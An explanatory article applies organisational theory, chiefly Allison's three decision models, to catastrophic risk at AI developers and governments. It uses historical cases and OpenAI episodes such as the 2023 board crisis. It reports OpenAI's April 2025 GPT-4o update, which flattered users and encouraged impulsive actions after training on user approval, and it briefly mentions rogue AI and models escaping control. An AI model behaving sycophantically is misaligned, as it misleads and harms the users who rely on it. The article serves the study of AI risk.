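# Organisational and bureaucratic failure inside AI developers and governments as a source of catastrophic risk

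## Developers and governments as single actors, and the alternatives

An organisational failure happens when the way a company or government divides work, information and authority leads to serious harm that nobody in charge chose. Engineers, sociologists and political scientists have studied such failures for decades in older hazardous fields such as nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation. Researchers now apply their ideas to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the companies that build the most capable AI models and the governments that regulate, buy and use them. They worry that these models may become dangerous enough for ordinary mistakes, such as an unread warning or a test of the wrong version, to cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of very many people or damage from which humanity cannot recover.

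Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, observe that research has concentrated on the danger that AI systems become too powerful, too autonomous or too misaligned with human values, and has given far less attention to the institutions that build them. They also argue that these institutions are predisposed to drift towards failure, citing parallels with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Such parallels can show how a failure might happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will.

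A *model evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, testers might give it a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models in its own work, often before public release, so some of the danger can arise before launch. *Loss of control* means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

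### The single-actor model

The *single-actor model* treats a company or state as one decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs. Journalists do the same informally when they write that a laboratory "decided" to release an AI model, or that Washington "fears" falling behind Beijing. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) defines the model precisely for states. In this version, a nation has one set of goals, sees one set of alternatives, makes a single estimate of the consequences of each, and picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest.

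The analyst then explains an action by looking for the goal that would make it sensible. Allison's example is Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union who asked why Moscow had put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. They checked each possible Soviet objective against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, for instance, because a probe would not have needed the larger, more expensive and more visible missiles that Soviet crews were also installing.

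Treating a developer or government as a single actor requires little inside information. The analyst imagines himself in the actor's place and works out what he would do, which Allison, borrowing a phrase from the economist Thomas Schelling, calls "vicarious problem solving". He can do this without minutes, interviews or an organisation chart, which is an advantage with AI developers, whose internal deliberations outsiders seldom see. The method also reduces the activity of thousands of people to something simple enough to reason about, and Allison called it a fruitful assumption for many purposes. But he objected that it obscures the fact that policy is made by a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors. The method also has a logical weakness, because it infers the goal from the act, and an ingenious analyst can find a goal to fit almost any act.

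### Allison's three models

Allison expanded his argument into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. He asked why the United States had responded to the Soviet missiles with a naval blockade of Cuba, and answered three times, using a different model each time. The case ought to favour the single-actor model, since a small group of men made the decision together under the threat of nuclear war. If the other two models help explain something important even in this case, they are worth applying to other cases.

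Model I is the single-actor model. In Model II, the *organisational process model*, an organisation's actions are the output of its existing routines. In Model III, the *bureaucratic politics model*, a decision results from bargaining among people with different posts and interests. The historian Barton Bernstein notes in his review of the book, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that the 1999 edition calls Model II "organization behavior". He finds some of the book's conceptual problems unresolved.

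Allison explains the difference with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that a single player is following a plan. After several games, they might start to suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players who share power over the pieces and bargain over the moves. In that last case, black could lose a knight for no gain to black as a whole, while the player in charge of one rook ends up with a more important rook.

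Although Allison's models were applied to foreign policy, there are two reasons to think they carry over to a technology company. Hood (2020), in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, reports that Allison and Zelikow thought the models also applied below the level of national strategy, particularly to organisations in unpredictable environments, such as the armed forces. The stronger reason is that Models I and II are closely related to theories about business. Allison took much of Model II from Herbert Simon's work on organisations and from Richard Cyert and James March's theory of how business firms behave, and he described Model I as an analogue of the economist's rational entrepreneur.

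Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. An evaluation suggests that the model gives novices enough help with making a biological weapon to cross a danger threshold in the company's frontier safety policy. The result is noisy, with two runs of the test above the threshold and one below. If the model is over the threshold, the policy requires safeguards that would take two months to build.

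In Model I the unit of analysis is a choice, and the whole company makes it. Call the cost of the delay *D*, the probability that the model really is over the threshold *p*, and the loss that the company would then suffer from an unprotected release *L*. If the delay would remove that loss entirely, the company launches when

*p* × *L* < *D*.

If the delay costs $50 million and launching without it carries a 10% chance of a $400 million loss, the expected loss is $40 million and the company launches. A liability law that raised the possible loss to $600 million would raise the expected loss to $60 million, and the company would wait. Allison's general proposition for this model is likewise that raising the cost of an option makes the actor less likely to choose it. An analyst who sees the company launch will conclude that it thought the risk worth taking.

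Model II has a different unit of analysis, the output of an organisation. The analyst asks which teams handled the result and what procedures they already had. Perhaps the evaluation team has a rule that mixed results go back for another run, and a form with a box for "further testing". Allison expected organisations to search for solutions close to the symptom first, so the testers look for a bug in the test before anybody questions the launch. The launch checklist, which the product team wrote a year earlier, covers only failed tests, and no test has failed. The model is released on schedule without anyone having compared *p* × *L* with *D*.

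This version predicts that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it did yesterday. The company will probably treat an alarming test much as it treated the last one, and a procedure that staff have never rehearsed is likely to go badly. Allison thought that routines change slowly, with sharp change only after a major crisis. The liability law from the first version would make little difference here until somebody rewrote the checklist.

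In Model III, the unit of analysis is a political outcome, which results from bargaining among people who hold different posts. To explain one, the analyst has to find out who took part, what power each of them had, and through which channel the decision ran. Suppose an AI developer is deciding when to launch a model. The head of safety wants to delay. The head of product has promised customers a date. The head of research does not want to lose computing time to a second round of training, and the chief executive, who is raising money, wants to keep every option open. They settle on a launch on the promised day, to paying customers only, behind a filter that the head of safety thinks too weak and the head of product thinks too strict. None of them proposed this at the start, and Allison held that much government action comes about in the same way, as a result "distinct from what anyone intended".

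Predictions in Model III start from the post each person holds. Allison quotes the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", though he adds that personality and old commitments also matter. Removing the head of safety from a meeting therefore changes the forecast, even if the danger and the drawbacks of delay stay the same. Allison also noticed that people who are unsure of a recommendation tend to lose to people who are sure, which puts anyone who honestly reports a noisy test at a disadvantage.

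Allison applied the three models to the risk of nuclear attack. Under Model I, an attack is less likely when each side could retaliate after being struck first, because attacking would be suicidal. Under Model II, the analyst examines what happens when forces go on alert, and the physical controls and standing procedures that determine who can fire a missile. Under Model III, the analyst asks which individuals could order an attack and whether it would solve a problem for any of them. A state could therefore look safe under Model I but alarming under Models II and III.

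The second and third models are much harder to apply. Allison presented his propositions about organisations as tendencies that hold "more or less", and said that explaining a particular case requires detailed knowledge of the organisation involved. Bargaining is even harder to document, because documents rarely record it, each participant knows only a small part of the story, and memories soon become biased. Researchers studying AI developers face the same difficulty.

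### The parts of a developer and of a state

Names and boundaries differ between companies and countries, but most cases in the AI literature involve some of the following units.

| Unit | Main job | What its people chiefly watch |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | | |
| Research | Trains new models and improves them | Capabilities, computing power |
| Product | Turns models into services and plans launches | Customers, revenue, dates |
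| Security | Protects models and computer systems from theft and intrusion | Breaches, suspicious access |
| Safety | Runs evaluations and designs safeguards | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour |
| Board | Appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive | What executives bring to it |
| Investors | Supply money, sometimes in return for votes or board seats | Growth, returns |
| **State** | | |
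| Leader's office | Settles disputes between ministries and handles crises | Whatever is most urgent that day |
| Ministries | Run policy in one field, such as trade or defence | Their own field and budget |
| Intelligence | Collects and assesses secret information | Foreign powers, hidden threats |
| Military | Plans and carries out operations | Readiness, rival forces |
| Regulator | Enforces the law on developers | What the law lets it demand |

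Nobody could run a large developer or a state without dividing problems among specialised units. This lets specialists give each problem far more attention than a leader could. But in Allison's account, whoever is responsible for a problem also gains a good deal of power over how to see it and what to do about it. Units also develop interests of their own. President Kennedy's first defence budget gave the US Air Force about 4% more money, but the Air Force protested loudly because its share of the total had fallen.

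Rank matters as well as field. In Allison's description of Washington, junior officials frame most of the problems and draft most of the options, and their main difficulty is getting a senior person's attention. The president has a crowded schedule and deals with whatever comes next on it. A tester at an AI company who finds something alarming is in much the same position as the junior officials. She needs *escalation*, which means that somebody passes her warning to a person with the authority to act on it.

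### Organisational failure, gambles, races and malice

Organisational failure has had its own heading in writing on AI risk since at least 2023. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey for a wide audience, sorted the sources of catastrophe into four categories and gave each a characteristic kind of cause:

- malicious use, where people intentionally employ AI to do harm (intentional);
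- the AI race, where competition pushes companies and states into unsafe deployment (environmental or structural);
- organisational risks, meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them (accidental);
- rogue AIs, where people lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves (internal).

Under the organisational heading, they said a developer might leak a dangerous model by accident, let someone steal it, spend too little on safety research, or suppress its employees' concerns. They proposed audits, several layers of defence and better information security as remedies. "Accidental" is a slightly awkward label for this list, since a manager who silences a colleague does so on purpose. The label fits better if it refers to the catastrophe, which the manager did not want.

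Malice is the neighbouring category easiest to distinguish from organisational failure, because it requires a person who wants the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can produce dangerous outcomes without such a person or a misaligned AI, when choices that look reasonable locally combine to undermine safety.

Races arise between organisations, so two developers with faultless internal communication could still both cut their testing short because each expects the other to launch first. Inside a company, the race creates *production pressure*, which is pressure from deadlines, rivals or budgets to keep work moving. This pressure makes it harder to stop for safety. Organisational failure concerns how a company handles a warning under that pressure. Facing the same rival and deadline, one company may stop a launch because of a test result, while another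 may fail to pass that result from one team to the next.

The four-part scheme has no separate category for a leader's deliberate gamble, which is the case people most easily confuse with organisational failure. A chief executive gambles when they read an accurate report, understand that the model may be dangerous and release it anyway. Better reporting lines would not change that decision, but a liability law or a stronger board might. In an organisational failure, the report gets lost, reaches the top in a form that conceals the danger, or leads to a compromise that nobody would defend as safe.

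It can be hard to tell whether a government chose a disaster knowingly or arrived at it through its internal processes. Admiral Yamamoto, who designed the attack on Pearl Harbor, predicted victories for six months to a year and had no confidence in a war of two or three years, but Japan attacked anyway. The attack can be read as a gamble the nation took knowingly. Allison instead treats it as the result of a stream of decisions inside the Japanese government, possibly without any one person weighing the whole war and choosing it. A historian would need a record of who knew what and who could have said no to settle which description is right.

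Problems in one category can also contribute to problems in another. A thief may steal a model out of malice, but succeed because security is poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives other examples: weak permissions can widen access to a system, and a poor evaluation can miss dangerous behaviour in a model that later escapes control. Sharing responsibility can reduce risk when roles are clear and people have the power to intervene, because a second team can catch what the first one missed. It becomes dangerous when neither team takes on consequential work.

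## Standard procedures that produce the wrong response

A *routine*, the building block of Allison's organisational process model, is a fixed way of handling a recurring kind of event, such as a checklist, a form or a drill. In the 1940s and 1950s, the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon explained that people need routines because they try to choose sensibly but lack the time, information and mental capacity to compare every option, a condition he called *bounded rationality*. They therefore *satisfice*, meaning they set a standard in advance and accept the first option that meets it.

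Suppose each option has a value *v*. The single actor of Model I examines all the options and picks the one with the highest *v*. A satisficer sets a minimum, *A*, looks at the options one at a time and stops at the first for which *v* ≥ *A*. A seller who wants at least £300,000 for a house accepts the first offer, of £305,000, and never learns that a neighbour would have paid £340,000. This saves a lot of effort, but the result depends on the order in which offers arrive and on what the seller includes in *v*. If she counts only the price, she will rate a buyer who cannot pay until next year the same as one who offers the same amount now.

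Richard Cyert and James March applied similar ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of people whose goals conflict. The coalition never works out one overall goal, but gives each goal a minimum level, such as a sales target or a budget limit, and attends to the goals one after another as problems arise. Managers avoid forecasting where they can by relying on rules, contracts and industry custom, and they look for new solutions mainly when they miss a target. A launch process with separate tests for usefulness, safety and popularity fits this description, because each test has its own minimum and nobody has to decide how much popularity is worth a given loss of safety.

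Routines also let large numbers of people act together. Allison compares an organisation to a football team, whose eleven players carry out a play they have practised and would fail if each did whatever he thought necessary. He argues that, with the same talent, time and resources, standard procedures give better results on average than treating every case individually. But organisations that rely on them tend to handle unusual cases slowly or badly, and a catastrophe is almost by definition unusual.

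### Four ways a routine can fail

An organisation may have no routine for responding to an event. In December 1941 American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' warning of a Japanese air attack, but it still succeeded. Allison's explanation comes from the Pearl Harbor historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who found that the defenders had no capacity to respond to a warning. General MacArthur had ordered his heavy bombers to a safer airfield after an earlier alert, but the order had not been carried out. The army had instead kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do.

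People may also notice an event but respond with the wrong routine. General Walter Short, who commanded the US Army in Hawaii, took a warning of war in late November 1941 as a warning of sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together in the open so that guards could watch them easily, which also made them easier for Japanese pilots to hit. Army intelligence in Washington had a similar bias. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, had asked in 1940 for a new branch to evaluate intelligence, but the extra staff were assigned to existing work against spies and subversives.

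At Pearl Harbor, the navy continued a routine it should have stopped. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, and news that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their code machines. The FBI had told him that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Yet the fleet followed the same routine on 7 December as it had the day before, and most of its battleships were in harbour when the attack came.

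Finally, an approval routine can work as designed and still measure the wrong thing, as happened when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025 (described below). These failures need different repairs. A missing routine has to be written, while one that runs too long needs a rule for stopping it. Better rules for recognising events would have helped General Short, but they do little for a company whose tests don't check for the fault that matters.

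### Soviet missiles in Cuba

Allison used the Cuban missile crisis to show how routines affected what both sides did. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles from photographs that a U-2 spy plane took on 14 October 1962. He later doubted that he and his advisers would have chosen as prudently if the pictures had come a week later. Allison attributed the date of the discovery to ordinary procedure. A CIA agent saw the rear of an offensive missile on 12 September, but agents' reports normally took nine to twelve days to reach headquarters. This one arrived on 21 September, two days after the heads of American intelligence had estimated that Moscow would not put such missiles in Cuba.

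No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Chinese forces had shot down a U-2 on 9 September, and American officials feared that an outcry over another loss would end the flights. The committee that approved the flights therefore kept them away from the west of the island, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were almost ready. Allison thought these procedures defensible. Faster reporting would have endangered agents, and false reports were so common that the CIA's file on missiles in Cuba for 1959 was five inches thick, even though no Soviet arms had arrived by then.

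A Soviet routine then helped the Americans. Colonel Wright of the CIA noticed that the anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba formed a trapezoid, like those that protected strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. In *Essence of Decision*, Allison argued that Soviet rocket forces also built the nuclear missile sites in Cuba as they did at home, to a standard pattern and without camouflage, although the plan depended on secrecy.

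Fritz Ermarth, reviewing the book for intelligence officers in *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, objects that Allison had too little information about the Soviet side and that the same facts also fit a rational-actor account. Soviet leaders may have known that they could not hide the missiles from Washington for long. Kennedy was saying in public that Cuba held no offensive missiles, and the Soviets may have taken this as a sign that he would tolerate the deployment as long as both governments kept it quiet. In that case, the visible sites were not a mistake. Ermarth also doubts that Moscow would have let such a delicate operation run on unexamined procedures.

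Later archives settled part of this dispute. Allison and Zelikow could draw on Kennedy's tapes and some Soviet files for the 1999 edition. The Russian Ministry of Defence declassified more military documents in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute that published them in English. In one of them, *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division*, Major-General Igor Statsenko (1962) describes his division's efforts at concealment in Cuba. His men unloaded missiles only at night, wore Cuban uniforms on the road and gave no orders in Russian. They also staged fake road accidents and sent out decoy columns of heavy vehicles.

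The effort to hide the missiles failed at the launch sites, partly because Soviet equipment and instructions did not suit Cuba. The camouflage nets matched the vegetation of middle latitudes and stood out against tropical leaves. Planners had expected palm groves to hide the missiles, but Statsenko's officers counted about 50 palms per hectare, which covered only a sixteenth of the ground. Surveyors found better places among hills, but their superiors rejected one group of sites because it did not match the General Staff's directive and another because it lay under an international air route. At home the troops would have lived in dugouts, but the soil was too wet for these, so they used tents, which were easy to see from the air.

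Statsenko also blamed haste. His division was among the last to arrive, during the rainy season, and its crews had to build launch pads around the clock, with no time to finish hiding them. He had an interest in blaming the planners, but he supports his complaints with measurements and the names of the rejected sites. His evidence counts against Allison's claim that the rocket forces neglected camouflage, but it supports the broader claim that existing equipment and instructions limit what an organisation can do, even when its members see the problem.

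Routine does not explain the whole plan either. Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink* traces the palm-tree idea to Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet missile forces. Biryuzov, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev after a visit that the trees would hide the missiles. Radchenko and Zubok regard the deployment as a badly thought-out gamble by Khrushchev, who apparently never heard that the officers on the ground had found the palm-tree idea unworkable.

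### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week after the release, OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the approval process in unusual detail.

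The fault began in training. OpenAI improves a model by giving it prompts, scoring its answers with several *reward signals*, and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

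Four kinds of check stood between the model and the public:

| Check | What staff looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
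| A/B test | How a small group of users responded to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the launch process yet. The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease, and it launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

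The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. If users approve of flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will do well in a test that measures it, and a larger test group would only have made the misleading result more precise. The testers' unease was the only warning sign that didn't depend on user approval, and the process didn't specify how much weight it should have.

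Staff watched early use for two days. By Sunday 27 April they could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI then announced that it would add tests for sycophancy to its approval process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Volunteers would also try some updates before launch. The new sycophancy test is the kind of repair Cyert and March would have predicted, since it covers the fault that had just occurred. The commitment to act on testers'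 impressions is more ambitious because it could also catch faults that nobody has identified yet.

These are promises, however, and the company wrote the post-mortem itself. It attributes the decision to "we", so an outsider cannot tell how many testers were uneasy or whether the person who approved the launch had spoken to any of them.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker that received warnings from satellites meant to detect American missile launches. The computer reported one launch, then four more. Petrov's job was to pass such a warning up the chain of command, where leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He instead reported the warning as a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high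 clouds as launches.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for treating the warning as false. He had learned to expect a first strike with a great many missiles, so five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted that he had not been sure. His training helped him see that the warning did not fit what a real attack would look like. It is less clear that he alone prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning or waited for radar to confirm it.

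Petrov and OpenAI's testers both distrusted a clear reading from a machine. Petrov could act on his doubt because his judgement was the report his superiors received, whereas the testers could only add their doubts to a set of favourable numbers. Petrov's instruments also gave a false alarm, while OpenAI's missed a real danger. This difference limits how far Petrov's case can guide other organisations, because an officer who felt free to dismiss alarms would be a serious hazard during a real attack.

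### Agreeing thresholds and responses in advance

Safety planners usually respond to these failures by agreeing on thresholds and actions beforehand and rehearsing them. Each rule specifies a measurement, a threshold, an action and the person who must take it. Frontier safety policies contain many such rules. For example, a developer might decide that if two of three test runs show a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the head of security must restrict access to the model the same day.

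Such a rule lets staff decide how to treat a mixed result at a calmer time, before they know which launch it will delay. It can also stop a routine that would otherwise continue. If the navy had agreed in 1941 that the fleet would leave harbour once Japanese embassies began destroying their codes, Admiral Kimmel would not have had to work out what the news meant when it arrived.

A drill shows whether people can carry out the planned response. MacArthur's order to move the bombers was sensible, but a drill might have revealed that nobody was ready to obey it. The value of practice also depends partly on keeping the same people together. Statsenko complained that about 500 officers and up to 1,000 other soldiers in his division were replaced before it left for Cuba, and that he knew the abilities of only one of his five regimental commanders. He wanted missile units kept permanently at full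 strength, with people used to working together. A developer that reorganises its safety team soon after an emergency drill may lose much of what the drill taught.

Planners can only rehearse the events they think of. Allison calls these an organisation's "standard scenarios", and says that people go on preparing for them after conditions have changed. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed planes and trained pilots for combat with enemy aircraft, even while ground troops in Vietnam needed close air support. Having too few rehearsed responses can also be dangerous. In Allison's account, the Russian tsar in 1914 could order only full mobilisation or none, because his army had no procedure for a partial one, and full mobilisation set off processes that amounted to choosing war.

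AI developers face the same limit. OpenAI had extensive tests for the severe dangers on its list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no launch test for sycophancy. It acknowledged in the post-mortem that it could not predict every issue. A longer list helps with faults people have already imagined, but new models may behave in ways nobody has seen before.

One answer is a catch-all rule that lets staff stop a launch over a result they cannot explain, as OpenAI promised to do. But such a rule can also delay sound updates. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 updates in a year and two of these have a serious fault. Blocking all 20 causes 18 needless delays, and is worthwhile only if a faulty update does more than ten times as much harm as a delay. After several needless delays, managers may start to overrule the testers, especially if the only evidence is a feeling.

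A limited release can make this trade-off easier, because a small group of users may expose a fault before it reaches everyone. It works best when the developer can undo the harm. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not have recalled a stolen model or one whose files it had published. When the harm can't be undone, staff have to be able to stop the work before release, even if the evidence is no stronger than the testers' unease in April 2025.

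## Decisions as the outcome of rivalry between units

OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but other people decided how much weight to give that unease. The result of such bargaining depends on who attends the meeting, who controls its agenda, who holds a formal veto, and whether they would accept the consequences of using it.

Control of the agenda can settle the result even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose three executives rank three options for a new AI model:

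| Executive | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Delay | Launch with a filter | Launch now |
| Head of product | Launch with a filter | Launch now | Delay |
| Head of research | Launch now | Delay | Launch with a filter |

The head of product has business customers who want the filter, while the head of research would rather delay the launch than run a filter that uses scarce computing power. Two of the three prefer a delay to a filtered launch, two prefer a filtered launch to launching now, and two prefer launching now to a delay. If the chair first calls a vote between a delay and a filtered launch, the delay wins but then loses to launching now. If the first vote is between a filtered launch and launching now, the filtered launch wins but then loses to a delay. Companies seldom vote on launches, but an executive who decides which two options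 a meeting compares has much the same power as the chair.

A veto is also worth less than it looks if using it is expensive. Suppose a safety committee could prevent a harm that it values at *H* by blocking a launch. Using the veto would cost it *C*, perhaps in lost staff or the members' own jobs, and there is a probability *q* that other people will get the decision reversed. The committee gains by using its veto only if

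(1 − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

If *H* is 100 and *C* is 30, the left side is 80 when *q* is 0.2. This is more than 30, so the committee should block the launch. When *q* is 0.8, the left side falls to 20, and the committee allows a launch it thinks is dangerous. An outsider who sees no vetoes could easily mistake this for agreement.

### Bargaining and the garbage can model

Some decisions that look like the result of a struggle are closer to accidents of timing. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations with unclear goals, members who do not fully understand how their work produces results, and participants who come and go. Olsen had watched a university committee search for a new dean. Professors missed meetings because they were travelling, and the committee misread the current dean's silence about the candidates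 as a lack of support. It appointed none of the candidates, and the head of the committee became dean.

In the model, problems, solutions and participants arrive separately and come together only on occasions for a decision, such as a budget meeting. A solution may exist before anyone has a problem for it to solve. The three researchers simulated the process on a computer and found that most decisions did not resolve a problem. People often decided before the relevant problem reached them, or after it had moved to another meeting.

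Suppose an AI developer approves a launch on Thursday, while its only biologist is at a conference, and her worrying test result arrives on Friday. Nobody outvoted her, so the fix is a rule that the meeting cannot approve a launch without her result. If she had attended and lost the argument, she would need more power instead. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by checking whether people changed their positions in response to threats and offers, which is a sign of bargaining, or whether the decision depended on who happened to be in the room.

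### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's founders had tried to settle in advance who would have control. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report chief executive Sam Altman's testimony that the founders did not want one person in charge of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in every subject. Altman also said he had distrusted Elon Musk's offer to take total control and reduce it later, because leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

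By late 2023 a non-profit board of six controlled OpenAI. A majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left that year, so four votes were enough. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in cash and computing credits but had only a minority stake and no seat on the board.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, spent months collecting evidence against Altman. According to *OpenAI #16*, Zvi's newsletter commentary on a *New Yorker* investigation, Sutskever assembled seventy pages of internal messages and sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also expressed doubts about Altman to directors. On 16 November the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. It announced the decision the next day,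 stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The directors were reluctant to explain further. Murati and other executives told them to justify the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. Investors pressed for Altman's return, but on 19 November the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as chief executive.

On 20 November Microsoft announced a new research team under Altman, and OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to join it unless the board resigned. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures from about 700 employees, and the total later reached 745 out of 770. Sutskever signed, although he was on the board. Another article in Fortune (2023) described Microsoft as clearly the most powerful party. Altman was back by 22 November, and only one of the directors who had voted against him kept a seat. Altman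 and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

| Party | Formal power | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| Board majority | Could dismiss the chief executive | Could not make the staff stay |
| Executives | Ran the company under the board | Could resign together |
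| Staff | None over the board | Could move to Microsoft as a group |
| Microsoft | Minority stake, no seat | Could employ nearly everyone |

Bargaining explains OpenAI's reversal better than a single-actor account, which would have to suppose that the company lost confidence in its chief executive and regained it within five days. The directors' legal authority stayed the same, but the consequences of using it became clear. Timing also mattered, because the three vacancies on the board made a majority to remove him possible, and a pending share sale that valued the company at $86 billion gave employees a financial reason to want stability.

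The crisis is weaker evidence that a board can never win such a fight, because these directors gave the staff little reason to side with them. Murati, for example, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation because she feared OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Anonymous sources described a conflict over how fast to sell AI products, but Shear denied that a specific disagreement about safety caused the dismissal.

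Other testimony concerned control of the agenda. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without consulting it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her company lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. If her account is right, the safety board's power to review that model depended on somebody checking Altman's claim with the lawyers.

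Both women gave evidence in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns a competing AI company. Altman mostly responded to accusations of dishonesty by asking for the specific testimony or saying he was unaware of it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether the accusations were true.

### The pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. People disagree about what the pledge covered and whether OpenAI kept it.

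In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's total allocation never came close to 20%. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a member of the team. These sources are anonymous and may overlap. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but later said it was honouring the pledge, which it said covered safety work across the whole company. This reading is strained, because the original announcement promised the computing power in the same sentence that introduced the team.

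The pledge was also vague about timing. According to Quartz, one person told Kahn that OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and 400 units four years later, the team would get 20 units in the final year on the first reading (5% of the new total) and 5 units on the second (1.25%). A small share of OpenAI's total computing power would therefore not prove that it had broken its promise. The refused requests are better evidence, because they suggest that the team wanted more computing power and could not get it.

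Sutskever was a co-founder and a director when OpenAI made the pledge, so the team began with a powerful advocate. But with no yearly schedule to cite, it had to bargain over each request with people who also wanted the chips. Sutskever lost his board seat after the crisis, which probably weakened the team's position, although the reports do not date the refusals. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work into broader research.

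### Who can stop a release in 2026

OpenAI has since restructured, and its business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors, although it owns 22.5% of the company and Microsoft owns 23.3%. Under the frontier safety policy in force at the start of 2026, a group of staff reviewed safety evidence and advised the chief executive or his delegate, who made the decision. A safety committee of the foundation's board could halt a release.

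At Anthropic, the chief executive decided together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the company's frontier safety policy, and informed the board. A separate trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. Google DeepMind has no comparable board of its own because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's published rules assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils.

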